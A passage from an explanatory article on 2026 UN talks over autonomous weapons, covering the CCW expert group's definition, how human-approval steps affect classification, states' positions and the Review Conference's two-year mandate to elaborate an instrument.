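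States also interpreted what they had agreed in different ways. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said shortly before the adoption that it understood references to control and human judgement to "not establish new legal standards" or require constant direct human control. It took provisions containing "must" to reflect only the obligations each state already had. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

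Russia told the preparatory committee that human control was important for complying with IHL, but that its forms and methods should be "left up to states to decide". It saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. On this view, one state could require a person to approve every strike, while another could treat programming before the mission as enough. Both would still have to obey IHL, but other states would have no agreed standard of control to cite when criticising the state that relied on programming.

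According to a post on Articles of War, the Lieber Institute's blog, the final report "does little more than reiterate" existing international humanitarian law. Türkiye considers that appropriate. Human Rights Watch wanted more but considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiations, and the chair pointed out that it gave states an agreed definition.

### When does a permission step keep a weapon outside the definition?

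The December text covers weapons that can carry out all three targeting tasks "without intervention by a human operator". A weapon that needs approval before each engagement seems to fall outside this definition, because the approval is a human intervention in the last task.

On 4 September, before the report was adopted, the chair put a more demanding interpretation on record. He said that in paragraph 25 of the near-final text, the words "is capable of" applied to everything that followed, including how the weapon engages a target. Under this reading, the weapon's primary function and intended purpose did not matter. The group had considered proposals based on those tests but had not adopted them.

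He did not mention permission steps, but his test has consequences for them.

| How the approval works | Can the weapon engage without it? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| The firing circuit needs a signal that only the operator can send | No | Outside the definition |
| The crew can turn off the approval setting | Yes | Inside, even while the setting is on |
| A software update could remove the approval | Not as delivered | Unclear |

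If a weapon's human permission step is a setting, its classification stays the same even if the crew chooses to have an operator approve every shot for years. The weapon can still identify, select and engage targets by itself. Foundation's Phantom could be this kind of weapon, and the American directive would treat such weapons in much the same way.

A weapon that can be updated is harder to classify. If any possible modification counts as a capability, the definition might cover almost every armed drone with target-recognition software. If only the installed version counts, a manufacturer could sell a weapon with a fixed permission step and remove it after a war begins. The December text partly addressed this with a request that states review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. A sensible reading would therefore classify the weapon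 in the form in which it was delivered and reassess it after an update, but the chair's statement doesn't settle the question.

An outsider might not be able to tell which kind of weapon a state has. The test depends on the software, but Türkiye insisted that nothing in the report should require states to share source code. A demonstration in which the weapon waits for approval would not show that it always has to wait.

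A weapon that met the definition would be subject to the report's restrictions, but it would not be unlawful for that reason alone. A state could use a well-designed permission step as one way of exercising control and judgement over it. A weapon outside the definition would be subject to IHL but not to those restrictions. Even if its operator approved every proposal by reflex, the group's elements would not apply, because a person still had to press the button. The December text included a call for states to mitigate automation bias, but only for weapons that met the definition.

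A weapon can still meet the definition when a human chooses a class of targets, but the near-final text treated a "specific group of targets" differently. The chair said the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack must determine such a group themselves, and gave the example of a particular formation they had identified. The American directive makes nearly the same distinction.

These classifications would matter more if states accepted the ICRC's treaty demands. In August the ICRC proposed adding a paragraph, 35 bis, to the July draft that would prohibit autonomous weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the Mine Ban Convention's definition of an anti-personnel mine. Under such a ban, a gun that could fire only with an operator's approval might remain lawful. A gun designed to attack people by itself would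 be prohibited, even if its crew normally kept the approval setting on.

Beyond the battlefield, the ICRC feared that police forces might use such weapons against people, and that armed groups or criminals might acquire them. The UN human rights office similarly warned about armed groups and criminals before the conference, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

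The definition requires the system to include a weapon, so a disposal robot's capabilities matter only if it has one. A disruptor used to make a bomb safe isn't normally a weapon. A robot that finds suspect objects and fires a disruptor at them without approval would therefore normally fall outside the definition, even though it might appear to identify, select and engage them. If an army fitted the robot with a machine gun, its original purpose wouldn't keep it outside the definition, because the chair's test ignores purpose.

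### The Review Conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Campaigners wanted it to start treaty negotiations based on the September report. Four days before it opened, Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in calling for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new CCW protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots wanted the prohibitions to cover weapons that target people and those that humans can't meaningfully control, so the campaign still used the idea of "meaningful" control after diplomats had dropped the word.

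The ICRC wanted negotiations in 2027, while Russia wanted another mandate for the expert group, which it said should remain a forum for discussion. Austria had told the preparatory committee that more deliberation would not resolve the disagreements, because delegates needed to work towards a concrete result.

Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed that the conference start negotiating a legally binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Most countries supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing Swiss public radio and television. The conference president said some delegations had also objected to the word "negotiate".

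Talks continued through the night of 20 November. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian article based partly on the Guardian's reporting, says Russia resisted tighter restrictions and dragged out the process. Ukraine, which has more recent experience of these weapons than most countries, was among the states that supported or were willing to accept a protocol.

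On 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. The expert group will draft it and recommend its legal status, and one option could be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The new mandate goes further than the previous one, which only required the group to formulate elements. But the group's recommendation will again need consensus, so the states that opposed binding rules in November can oppose them again in 2028.

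The conference president said the work would clarify which weapons states could prohibit under IHL and which they could regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that the mandate fell short of Secretary-General António Guterres's goal of a binding instrument by the end of 2026. She was also disappointed that procedural disputes had prevented the conference from reviewing how states were applying the CCW's existing rules.

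The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome "watered-down", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delaying put civilians at risk because armed forces were already using the technology. The mandate does not restrict those weapons while drafting continues.

Reported support for negotiations has grown. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, 66 of them CCW parties. By September, Human Rights Watch put the total at 76, including 70 CCW parties (about 55% of the membership). LB.ua reported that more than 100 states favoured a new treaty in November.

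The General Assembly has produced larger majorities, but on different questions. In its 2025 resolution, 80/57, it asked the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed a resolution that the ICRC described as a call to negotiate an instrument. An instrument doesn't have to be legally binding, so a vote for that resolution isn't necessarily a vote for a treaty.

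One opponent can't block a General Assembly resolution, because the Assembly votes by majority, but it doesn't oblige states to change their weapons. Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did with the Mine Ban Convention in 1997. Russia has said discussing autonomous weapons in another forum would be counterproductive. A treaty without the major military powers might contain stronger rules on human control, but it wouldn't bind the countries that stayed out. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the Mine Ban Convention.
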